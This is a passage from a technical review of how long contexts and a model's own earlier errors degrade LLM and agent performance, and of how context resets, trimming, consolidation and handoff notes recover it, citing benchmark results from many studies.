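So "context length alone" covers at least two effects, that of distance and that of the number of competing tokens. No test removed both. For these two models, whose position encoding represents only the distance between tokens, an input with the filler masked and the evidence beside the question would be equivalent to the short one. Clearing the history removes both effects, but moving important notes to the end of a long context removes only the effect of distance.

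The larger commercial models were much less affected, with one exception. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points in school mathematics, 1.0 in multiple choice and none on the variable sums, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points in mathematics. Claude was the exception, losing 67.6 points in multiple choice. The published table has identical rows for Claude's variable sums and programming, so at least one of those rows is probably a copying error. All five models date from early 2025 or before, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect persists in models trained more on long inputs.

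Du and colleagues propose a remedy close to a reset with handoff. The model recites the relevant evidence from the long input, then receives a new prompt containing only the problem and the recited evidence. The researchers compare this to opening a new chat. On school mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of essays added, it raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. With no essays, it still raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2%, so a few points of the gain come from the extra pass over the problem and the rest from the shorter context.

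GPT-4o gained less, since it had less accuracy to regain. On a test that requires combining information from several documents, reciting first raised its accuracy from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000. On an easier test, reciting made no difference at 128,000 tokens. Du and colleagues note that the smaller open models did worse with reciting than without it on these document tests, because they failed to retrieve the right evidence, which left it out of the second prompt. The model also sees the question while reciting, an advantage that an agent writing notes for its later work doesn't have.

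### Recent models at up to a million tokens

Developers now often report scores on MRCR v2, a test of long-context ability. The input is a long conversation in which the user makes several nearly identical requests, eight in the version most often reported. The model has to retrieve the response to a particular request, such as the third, and the other seven responses act as strong distractors. An agent faces a similar problem when its history contains eight versions of one file and it needs the third.

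| MRCR v2 score | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens | One million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | – | 18.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | – | 65.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 91.9% | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | – | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 36.6% |

R&D World reports the Gemini 3 Pro scores, which are Google's own. The comparison of Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 is from All Things How, a technology site summarising Anthropic's documentation. The remaining figures are from AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*. At the launch of Opus 4.6, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reported a slightly lower score, 76%, at one million tokens.

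The decline shrank for some models in early 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% at one million tokens, while Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.1%, and Opus 4.6 lost only about 14 points between 256,000 tokens and a million. But in April, Opus 4.7 scored 33 points lower than Opus 4.6 at 256,000 tokens and 46 points lower at a million. Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than Gemini 3 Pro at a million tokens. A model's ability to accept a million tokens is therefore a poor guide to how well it uses them.

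Opus 4.7's results also show that a worse score on this test needn't mean a worse agent. It solved 87.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 80.8% for Opus 4.6, and its lead was larger on a harder version, at 64.3% to 53.4%. On BrowseComp, where an agent searches the web for facts that are hard to find, Opus 4.7 scored 79.3%, down from 83.7% for Opus 4.6. A coding agent can reopen a file, so telling eight similar responses apart across hundreds of thousands of tokens may not matter much in most coding work.

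*CorpusQA* (2026) reports similar results for somewhat older models, using questions about a whole collection of documents rather than a single passage. With 128,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 82.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 80.2%. With a million, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 50.7%, still far ahead of the other two models tested at that length, including MiniMax-M1 at 11.6%. Unlike in Chroma's design, the work grows with the input, because a larger collection contains more to compare and add up. Part of the drop would therefore probably occur even in a model that used every token equally well.

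For the leading models of spring 2026, the steepest losses had mostly moved from tens of thousands of tokens to between 128,000 and a million, though not on every task or for every model. The species comparison by He ended within that range. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.1, which its *System Card* (September 2026) describes as an advance in coding and knowledge work, so these scores may understate what the newest models can do.

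### How an agent's history differs from test text

The experimenter supplies the text in all of these tests, but an agent produces its own history. This difference changes what one can infer about resets.

Most of the tests add text that is useless by design. Essays about start-ups don't help with a sum, and a distractor can only mislead. Removing such text loses nothing, so the tests measure what an agent could gain by clearing its context, but not what it could lose. Some of an agent's old tool results are as irrelevant as the essays, but others record which file contains the bug or which approach has already failed. The experiment with 20 and 50 search results is closer to an agent's situation because the longer input did contain more answers, and the extra text helped slightly on balance.

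Each test question also requires only one answer, while an agent has to make hundreds of choices in a row, so even a small decline in accuracy could cause many more failures. If an agent gets each step right 99.5% of the time and can't repair a mistake, it will complete 100 steps without error in 61% of attempts. If a long context lowers the figure to 99%, only 37% of attempts will succeed. But agents can often repair mistakes, for example by running a program and reading the error message, and a model has no such chance in a question-answering test. The drop in accuracy on a single question could therefore understate or overstate the harm to an agent.

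Chroma's researchers wrote their distractors by hand and knew which sentence was right, but an agent's history has no such labels. Its most misleading passages may be the agent's own wrong conclusions, written in the same style as its correct ones and followed by work that assumes they are true.

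## Tests in which models read their own earlier errors

An agent that makes a mistake usually keeps working with the mistake in its context. To measure the harm, researchers edit a model's history so that it contains more or fewer errors at the same length. Errors clearly hurt models that answer immediately. The effect varies a lot among models that reason first, and it is hard to separate from other effects in real agent runs.

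### Success over many steps at constant accuracy

The earlier example of an agent that can't repair its mistakes follows a general formula. If a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what came before, it completes t steps without error with probability p^t. Setting p^t equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for t gives the horizon, the number of steps the model can complete at that rate:

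H_s = ln(s) / ln(p).

For a success rate of 50%, a model with p = 0.99 has a horizon of 69 steps, and one with p = 0.999 has a horizon of 693. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains in the length of task a model can finish.

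In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed the same model for real agents, measuring a task's length by the time a human would need. Each agent then has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. In 2026, after further analyses, Ord concluded that the failure rate probably declines during a task, which is the opposite of what context rot would produce. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains why comparing different tasks can't show whether the risk falls within a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half 5%. The average risk is 3% at the first step. By step 50, most of the hard tasks have failed, so the average risk among the remaining runs is 1.5%, although no task has become easier.

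Comparisons in the other direction are just as hard to interpret. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where a constant error rate predicts 33.0%. The paper attributes the gap to agents persisting in their errors. However, its ten models averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, well above the 34% that the same calculation predicts from their short-task average. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) points to a better control, varying the share of errors in the earlier outputs while keeping the tested turn and the format of the history fixed.

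### Editing the history to contain errors

Sinha and colleagues ran a test of this kind using a task with easy steps that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 five-letter words a number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and outputs the new total.

The researchers first tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. By the formula above, that corresponds to an average accuracy of at most 95.5% per turn. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over many turns, but they made errors when they had to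 do both while keeping a total.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the models got worse during a run by measuring turn accuracy. A turn counts as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake doesn't make every later turn count as wrong. Turn accuracy still fell as the run went on, either because the context was getting longer or because it contained more mistakes.

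The researchers separated these causes by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varying the share that were wrong, and measuring accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, any drop since turn 1 comes from length. Any further drop when the history contains errors comes from the errors, because the length is the same. The researchers found both drops. The drop from length was smaller in larger models, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were close to perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But even their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors rose.

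Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text. After a long series of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation. The same ability to continue a pattern lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which may be why making models larger doesn't reduce the effect.

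They tried several remedies:

- **A sliding window.** The model, Gemma3-12B, saw only its most recent turns. It did better as the window shrank.
- **Self-checking.** At each turn, the model had to verify its previous total and recalculate it if necessary. This helped Gemma3 models early on, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models that reason before answering gained almost nothing, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking.
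- **Majority voting.** Taking the most common of several answers at each turn helped only slightly.
- **Reasoning before answering.** Qwen3 models trained to reason had the same accuracy at turn 100 whatever the share of errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

The window works because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past, and the dictionary stays in the prompt. Such tasks are called Markovian because the next step depends only on the current state. If the model had to report at turn 80 how often a word had appeared, the window would have deleted the earlier turns it needed to count. A window also keeps the latest total when it is wrong, so it can prevent new errors but not repair old ones. It both shortens the context and removes errors, so its benefit could come from either change.

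Reasoning helped only in models trained for it with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Gemma3 models instructed to think step by step still self-conditioned. The training may have weakened the tendency to continue a pattern. The harness also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, a form of trimming that may have helped. The models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, which at a constant error rate means about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

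### What regular resets could gain

To see how much a decline in accuracy can matter, suppose a task has 100 steps and the accuracy of each step falls evenly from 0.99 at the first to 0.95 at the last. The share of runs that finish without error is the product of the 100 probabilities. If the harness resets the context every 25 steps, accuracy returns to 0.99 each time and never falls below 0.98.

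| Policy | Runs without error |
|---|---|
| Full history | 5% |
| Reset every 25 steps | 22% |
| Reset every 10 steps | 30% |
| Accuracy constant at 0.99 | 37% |

The example assumes that one error ruins the run, that accuracy depends only on the number of steps since the last reset, and that a reset loses nothing the agent needs. The last assumption is the least realistic, but with three resets, the advantage disappears only if each one has a 40% chance of losing something essential. If accuracy falls only to 0.98 over the 100 steps, resets raise success from 22% to 32%, and a 12% chance of such a loss at each reset cancels the gain. Resets therefore help a model that handles long contexts well only if its handoffs are much more reliable.

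The falling accuracy in this example must come from length, not self-conditioning, because a run that has made no errors has none in its context. Earlier errors matter when a run can still succeed after a mistake, because they make further mistakes more likely and may make repairs less likely.

### Reasoning in chunks with the context cleared between them

In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn to lose almost nothing when its context is cleared. Their method, Delethink, divides a model's reasoning into chunks, the first of which has up to 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, the harness clears the context and restores only the problem, a short piece of the opening reasoning and the last 4,000 tokens. The model can then add up to 4,000 more, so five chunks allow 24,000 tokens of reasoning. Delethink is a form of trimming because the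 carried-over text stays word for word, but the model can use the end of each chunk as a handoff note.

The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. For comparison, they trained the same model to reason for up to 24,000 tokens with everything in context. The model that cleared its context did better on three sets of competition problems, and equally well or slightly better on science questions and programming. It also outscored a model trained to reason for only 8,000 tokens in total, which scored 5.5% lower, so the later chunks of reasoning improved its results.

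The difference grew when the researchers let the models reason for longer than in training. The full-context model stopped improving at about its training length, while the model with clearing kept improving up to 128,000 tokens. Clearing also saves computation, because the model never attends to the whole text. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training with an average of about 95,000 tokens of reasoning would take 7 months on one H100 chip with clearing and 27 months without it.

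Larger models could work this way without special training. With chunks of 16,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-120B solved 161 difficult science questions with clearing and 159 without, and Qwen3-30B solved 138 either way. The model and reasoning budget were the same in each comparison, so the net effect of clearing was close to zero. With chunks of 8,000 tokens, performance with clearing fell behind.

The researchers chose crosswords to try to make the method fail, because a model has to remember every word it has filled in. Clearing made little difference on 7×7 grids but lowered performance on 14×14 grids, where the filled-in words could exceed what the model carried over. Clearing suits mathematical reasoning better because a model tends to restate intermediate results as it works. An agent's search results and test logs are restated only if the agent writes them down. The experiment also doesn't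 isolate the effect of errors, because wrong results can remain in the last 4,000 tokens.

### Errors that persist without multiplying

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) followed up on Sinha and colleagues' work by scoring the parts of each answer separately. Qwen3-8B, answering without reasoning, processed 400 records one at a time. For each, it had to output the number of records so far, the record's code and the sum of two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of the code and sum. The harness kept all the answers, right or wrong, in the model's context.

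The counter made no mistakes in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps. Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each new record, without keeping it in the stored history. The counter failed in all 20 runs, while the codes and sums showed no clear change. At step 100 the block made the input only about 14% longer, so the harm probably came more from where and how the text interrupted the pattern than from the added length. When Serval inserted a list of previously seen codes before each record, the model made fewer mistakes about duplicates, but the counter again failed in every run, so notes that help with one part of a task can disrupt another.

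In a further experiment, Serval changed one count in the model's history to a value ten too high. All 20 runs continued from the wrong number and were still ten too high about 20 steps later. Each later answer added one to the number before it, so the error persisted without causing new ones, and Sinha and colleagues' measure of turn accuracy would count those answers as correct. A handoff note containing the wrong number would pass it on to the next instance, while a reset without a note would delete the count along with the error.

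A reminder of the exact count before each record returned all 20 runs to correct counting, usually within one step. Reminders also prevented failures when the irrelevant block was present. Over 200 steps, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs with the block alone, in 19 with the block and a neutral text of the reminder's length, and in none with the block and the reminder. A single reminder after the first mistake was less reliable. Of 15 runs that received one, four stayed correct to the end, four recovered for a while and relapsed, and five never recovered. The reminders came from an experimenter who knew the correct count. A harness could count records with ordinary code, but it has no independent source of the right answer for most of an agent's conclusions.

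Recognising duplicates depends on distant history, so a sliding window would make it impossible. But the model also got worse at it later in runs that kept the full history. After step 200, it missed 20 of 80 repeats from 150 steps earlier and wrongly reported 39 new codes as duplicates, up from one before step 200. The decline remained when Serval counted only steps before a run's first mistake of any kind, though this left just eight errors to analyse. Self-conditioning is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. These results come from one small model and one artificial task.

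### Whether reasoning removes the effect

The reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested could ignore their earlier answers because each step was easy to redo. On harder problems, wrong work in the context still hurts many reasoning models. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models mathematics, science, programming and puzzle problems, either alone or with one or two incorrect draft solutions. The models had to check each draft before solving the problem. The table averages their results over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

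| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
| Nemotron-32B | 76.1% | 61.6% | 57.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | 21.1% |

The two strongest models lost three points or less when shown one wrong draft, while GPT-OSS-20B lost about two thirds of its accuracy. For this table, Cheng and colleagues used only 60 problems, all of which good open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so the losses on a typical set would differ. The drafts came from the best open models on each task, so most models were reading another model's errors.

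Telling a model that the draft was wrong didn't remove the harm on most tasks. In a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, solutions written with the wrong draft in context were also closer to its structure than solutions written without it. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar effect that grows with repetition. Performance fell by 10–42% after one earlier mistake in the context and by 24–62% after five. The models also became more confident.

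These results favour a fresh start when the earlier attempt is wrong. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own solution, its accuracy fell from round to round, whereas a majority vote among independent attempts became more accurate as the number of attempts grew. Cheng and colleagues also trained this model to start over whenever it found an error in a draft. On one set of problems, its accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it had scored without a draft before this training. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts, which normally help.

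Keeping selected parts of a draft sometimes worked better than discarding it. In one method, the model first outlined a strategy without seeing the draft, then kept only the draft steps that seemed correct and useful. On one mathematics set, Nemotron-32B scored 92.0% with this method and 80.4% with a fresh start. GPT-OSS-20B, however, scored 45.8% with the filtered draft and 58.6% without any draft. Some of Nemotron's gain may come from the extra computation used for filtering.

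### Errors in the histories of working agents

Working agents tend to make mistakes in clusters. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, analysed 2,518 runs, most of them with a human-checked label for every step. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one, compared with 5.3% and 58.1% in command-line tasks. If these rates held throughout a run, clustering would raise the overall share of wrong steps from 3.0% to 4.8% in software engineering and from 5.3% to 11.2% in command-line tasks.

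Self-conditioning is not the only possible reason a model makes several errors in a row. Part of the task may be hard, or a wrong edit may have left the files in a state that makes the next step harder. Clearing the context would fix neither problem. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20–48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, but they had no edited histories for comparison and acknowledge that the judgment is subjective.

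Some evidence suggests that a record of errors can help. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of errors of a different type. A reset would delete the example of a successful repair. However, this comparison is also observational, and the types of error an agent has already repaired may simply be easier to repair.

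*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that very small models became more likely to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail, and about twice as likely again if the error message quoted the failed call. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) describe work by Gumaan on the same effect. Retrying from a clean context repeated the failed call most often, because the model had no record of the failure and so no reason to choose differently, and it didn't raise task success.

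A fresh start also fails if the agent would make the same decision again. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

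Pakhomov and colleagues came closest to repeating the edited-history experiment with capable agents. In their main test, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right entry for each square. They stopped runs after the agent entered a wrong value, edited the history and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from the same point. They then scored up to three squares that still needed the right value.

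| Change to the history | Squares correct at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 50.1% |
| The agent appears to have entered the right value, but the grid still holds the wrong one | 43.7% |
| The error stays, with a neutral note added | 50.6% |
| The error stays, with a note that identifies it and gives the right value | 65.8% |

Cleaning the history lowered success in the grid task, although it had helped in Sinha and colleagues' task. In their task, the running total exists only in the history, so correcting the history also corrects the total. In the grid task, the wrong value remains in the grid, and the cleaned history no longer shows that it needs fixing. The truthful note helped partly because it contains the answer, and three quarters of its gain came from the square it named. Most runs ended at the 24-step limit, so a higher limit might change the size of the effects.

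Neither edit is a reset, and Pakhomov and colleagues didn't test compaction or handoffs. A second experiment is more relevant to the risk of an agent losing the record of its actions. After the agent changed a database, the researchers replaced the confirmation with a message that the change had failed. In tasks where the change added a row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% when it saw the true confirmation. A bare reset deletes the confirmation, so the restarted agent has to inspect the database before acting or risk making the same change twice.

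## Conversations that go wrong and are restarted

Researchers planted the errors in the edited-history experiments, but in ordinary conversations a model often makes its own, because the user's first request leaves something out and the model guesses. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this hurts performance. They advised users to start again in a new conversation, which amounts to a manual reset with handoff.

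### One instruction in several pieces

Laban and colleagues began with tasks that have a complete instruction and a checkable answer. One is to work out how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The researchers split this into five pieces, or shards. The first contains only the question of how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The other four each add one detail, namely that he is fighting his sister, how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants, and how fast they melt.

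A second model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user and reveals at most one shard per turn. On pass/fail tasks, the conversation ends when the tested model answers correctly or the shards run out, so the model can make several attempts and passes if any is correct. As a control, the researchers put all the shards in one message as a bulleted list. If the splitting had lost information, scores would fall in the control too.

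They tested 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 600 instructions. The six tasks were writing Python functions, database queries and tool calls, solving school mathematics problems, captioning tables, and summarising about 20 documents. Models given the shards as a list kept 95.1% of the score they got with the original instruction. When the shards were spread over a conversation, they scored 39% lower on average. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the others. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into two shards was enough to cause the problem. Translating a document two sentences at a time caused no clear loss, probably because a model can translate each new pair without revising the earlier ones.

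Laban and colleagues ran every combination ten times and divided the drop into two parts. Aptitude, the 90th-percentile score for an instruction, fell by 16%. Unreliability, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, rose by 112%. On pass/fail tasks, these measures can count a lower success rate entirely as unreliability. For example, if a model solves a problem in all ten runs from the complete instruction but in only six of ten conversations, its aptitude on that problem stays at 100. Still, the results show that a model that fails in one conversation often succeeds in another with the same shards. At a success rate of 60%, two independent attempts include at least one success 84% of the time, which helps a user who can tell which answer is right.

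### How an early guess spoils later answers

Laban and colleagues favour the explanation that models answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions and then build on those assumptions. For example, Jay wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but melting reduces his net gain to 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will get three hours, and must then discard that answer instead of adjusting it.

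In a worse example from their conversations, the user asks Llama 3.1 8B for a calorie total, which should come to 85,000, and reveals the details over six shards. In its first reply, the model invents four pastries unrelated to the problem. When the real details arrive, it interprets them correctly but also revises its figures for the invented pastries. The calculation becomes needlessly complicated, and the model loses track of the request for a total. Its final answer covers only the mini blueberry muffins, which are half of the calculation.

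The wider data fit this account. In mathematics and programming, conversations averaged 30.9% when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4% when it waited until the last fifth. This comparison is observational, since the models chose when to answer. Answers also grew longer over a conversation. Even correct programs were 27% longer than those written from the complete instruction, which suggests that they still contained code from earlier guesses. The effect is related to self-conditioning, but here the model holds on to one particular wrong answer rather than a general pattern of errors.

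### What starting again repairs

Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone badly to open a new one and repeat the same information. Users can first ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into the new conversation. Results varied between runs, which supports trying again, and the single-message control supports consolidating first. But the researchers had checked the list used in that control, whereas a model summarising a failed conversation might mix in its own assumptions.

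A restart with consolidated instructions brings the instructions together and removes the failed attempts. Two other conditions help to separate the effects of these changes. In one, the user ends an ordinary conversation by restating all the instructions, while the failed attempts stay in the context. In the other, every message repeats all the earlier ones. The table gives average scores on the four pass/fail tasks.

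| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All shards in one message, no history | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| Conversation with a final restatement | 66.5% | 76.6% |
| Conversation in which every message repeats the earlier ones | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| Ordinary conversation | 50.4% | 59.1% |

Restating the instructions raised the smaller model's score by 16 points and the larger model's by 18. Removing the conversation as well added another 18 and 14 points, respectively, so the two changes contributed about equally. If anything, these figures understate the benefit of removing the conversation, because the models had several attempts with it and only one without it.

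Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025) automated the restart in *ERGO*. Their harness tracks how uncertain the model is about each token it writes. When the average uncertainty rises sharply from one turn to the next, the model rewrites the user's messages as one prompt, and a new instance with no history answers it. GPT-4o's score rose from 42.3% to 95.7% on database queries, from 67.9% to 89.3% in mathematics and from 65.0% to 82.0% on tool calls. *ERGO* took the scores for ordinary conversations from Laban and colleagues' runs instead of running them again. Restarting failed when the model couldn't rewrite the messages well. Llama 3.1 8B struggled to rewrite prompts containing large tables, and its captioning score fell slightly.

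Khalid and colleagues also compared ways of timing the resets, using Llama 3.1 8B and 50 questions per task. On tool calls, resets triggered by uncertainty raised scores by 12.5 points, resets after every five shards by 8.5, and resets at random moments by 4.5, so resets helped even when timed at random. On database queries, the uncertainty trigger raised scores by 40 points and the fixed schedule by 26, but the trigger also caused more than twice as many resets, so its advantage may not come from better timing.

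### Removing only the model's replies

Another way to isolate the harm from old attempts is to delete them but leave the user's messages spread over several turns. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" in 2,973 finished conversations and had the same model rewrite the last reply. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100. Splitting the instructions had lowered the five models' scores by about 19 points on average, so blanking the replies recovered roughly a seventh of the loss. The 2.7-point gain is much smaller than the 14 to 18 points in Laban and colleagues' comparison. The two studies used different models and scoring, but old replies may also be more useful while the instructions are still scattered, because they contain partial work that connects the pieces.

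The small average combines large gains and large losses. Blanking raised scores on tool calls by 22 points, lowered them in programming by 13, and lowered DeepSeek V3.2's score across all tasks by 15. On the pass/fail tasks, 303 of 595 failed conversations passed after blanking, and 195 of 1,329 successful ones failed. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, since repeated runs of the same edit did not always agree. In a subset of 264 conversations, short replacements raised the score by 6.9 points and replacements as long as the original replies raised it by 6.8, so length did not cause the gain.

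Li and colleagues then blanked one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had scored worse than the complete instruction. In 151 of them, removing a single reply could raise the score. But removal made no difference for 58% of the replies and lowered the score for 11%, and a reply's distance from the end was almost unrelated to its effect. Selective trimming could therefore beat a clean start if a harness could identify the harmful replies in advance, but the experiment identified them only by trying each edit and scoring the result.

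In these tests, the user's messages contain everything the model needs by design. In real conversations, they may not. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) gave four models shortened histories from public chat logs and had GPT-5 compare the responses. Deleting everything except the latest message made responses substantially worse. Keeping the user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply, a light form of compaction, often did better than keeping the full history. Keeping only the last exchange often did as well. One reason is that 36.4% of the users' later messages could stand alone.

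Huang and colleagues also used a model to look for errors carried over from earlier replies, and found them in 104 of GPT-5.2's responses (14.3%). They retested 96 of these cases with the old replies replaced by unrelated text of equal length, and all 96 errors disappeared. This rules out length as the cause, but the result was almost guaranteed because the errors were no longer in the history to be copied.

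### Whether the cause is a mismatch of intent

In February 2026, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argued that unreliability is the wrong diagnosis. Developers train models to be helpful, so guessing what a typical user wants is a reasonable response to a vague request. The trouble starts when the user doesn't correct the guess. The user means the next message as a new detail, but the model takes it as approval of what it has assumed. In their formal version, the probability of a response R given the conversation C is

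P(R | C) = Σ_I P(R | I) · P(I | C),

where I is a possible intent. The first factor is the ability to do a clearly stated task, and the second is the ability to infer which task the user means. Liu and colleagues place the failure in the second factor. They conclude that neither larger models nor better training can fix it alone, because the conversation lacks the information needed to identify the intent.

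The proposed remedy puts another model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the conversation and writes one complete instruction, which the assistant answers without seeing the history. The mediator follows rules that a model derived from five examples per task, each pairing a failed conversation with the corresponding complete instruction.

| Average over four tasks | Complete instruction | Conversation | Mediator's instruction |
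|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

The paper prints 92.7% for GPT-5.2 with complete instructions, but its four task scores average 91.1%.

The mediator in effect consolidates and restarts, and it recovers 20 to 24 points. The method of consolidation matters a great deal. With GPT-4o-mini, a plain summary reached only 54.7%, and a memory system that stores and retrieves facts about the user reached 56.5%. One of the mediator's learned rules was to collect details only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies. A user who follows Laban and colleagues' advice should probably ask the model explicitly to do the same.

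The theory fits real users better than it fits this benchmark. Real users may never state what they want, but in the benchmark the shards give the model the whole instruction by the last turn, and models do well when they get all the shards in one message. Still, if Liu and colleagues are right that better models will keep misreading people, restarts will remain useful as long as something reconstructs the request well.

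### Training models to wait

Chen, Wu and Leskovec showed in *Found in Conversation* (May 2026) that training can remove most of the loss, at least in small models. In the first of two stages, the model trains on example conversations in which the assistant asks for missing details or waits to answer until it has all the shards. The final answers in these examples are correct answers that the model itself gave when it received the whole task in one message.

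The second stage uses two copies of the model. The teacher receives all the shards in one message, while the student receives them over a conversation and writes its own intermediate replies. By the last turn, both have the same information. Training moves the student's probabilities for each token of the final answer toward the teacher's. The teacher doesn't need to be a stronger model, because the same model already performs well when it receives all the shards in one message.

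Chen and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In mathematics conversations, the trained models reached 92–100% of the original models' scores with all shards in one message. Phi-4, for example, rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, compared with an original single-message score of 89.4%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first stage of training alone raised accuracy from 44.7% to 55.6%, and both stages raised it to 71.7%. When the student was given prewritten intermediate replies instead of writing its own, accuracy reached only 60.0%. After brief further training, the models also recovered most of their losses on database queries and tool calls. However, the smallest model's score on single-message problems dropped by 7.6 points.

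These results are evidence against the claim that training can't fix the loss. A model that waits for the facts makes few wrong attempts, so restarting would help it little in conversations of this kind. But the simulated user was cooperative, and in the main tests it never changed its mind or corrected itself. Agents also differ from chatbots in that they often have their full instructions from the start and receive the evidence piece by piece from their tools. An agent can't always wait for all the evidence before acting, so it may still commit to a wrong diagnosis that a restart would remove.

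### The gap in newer models

The gap persists in models from 2026, though its size varies widely. In Li and colleagues' September test, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points when the instructions were split and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. Luna's loss was 29% smaller than GPT-4o's. Comparing the newer models' losses with the 2025 results would exaggerate the progress, because GPT-4o lost about 28 points in Laban and colleagues' version.

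Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models with access to document search on 750 questions that require several facts. Answer quality, measured by word overlap with the correct answer, fell by 11.7% on average when the models received the question in pieces. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores but lost 5.4 points out of 100, while Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7.

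Part of this loss arose because rewording a question as a list of clues changed which documents the search returned. But even when the search found all the supporting passages for both versions, the conversations scored 11.6 points lower. Restating the earlier clues without clearing the history closed the gap completely for some search methods, mainly those in which a language model first extracts names or keywords from the question.

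## Search agents that discard their history

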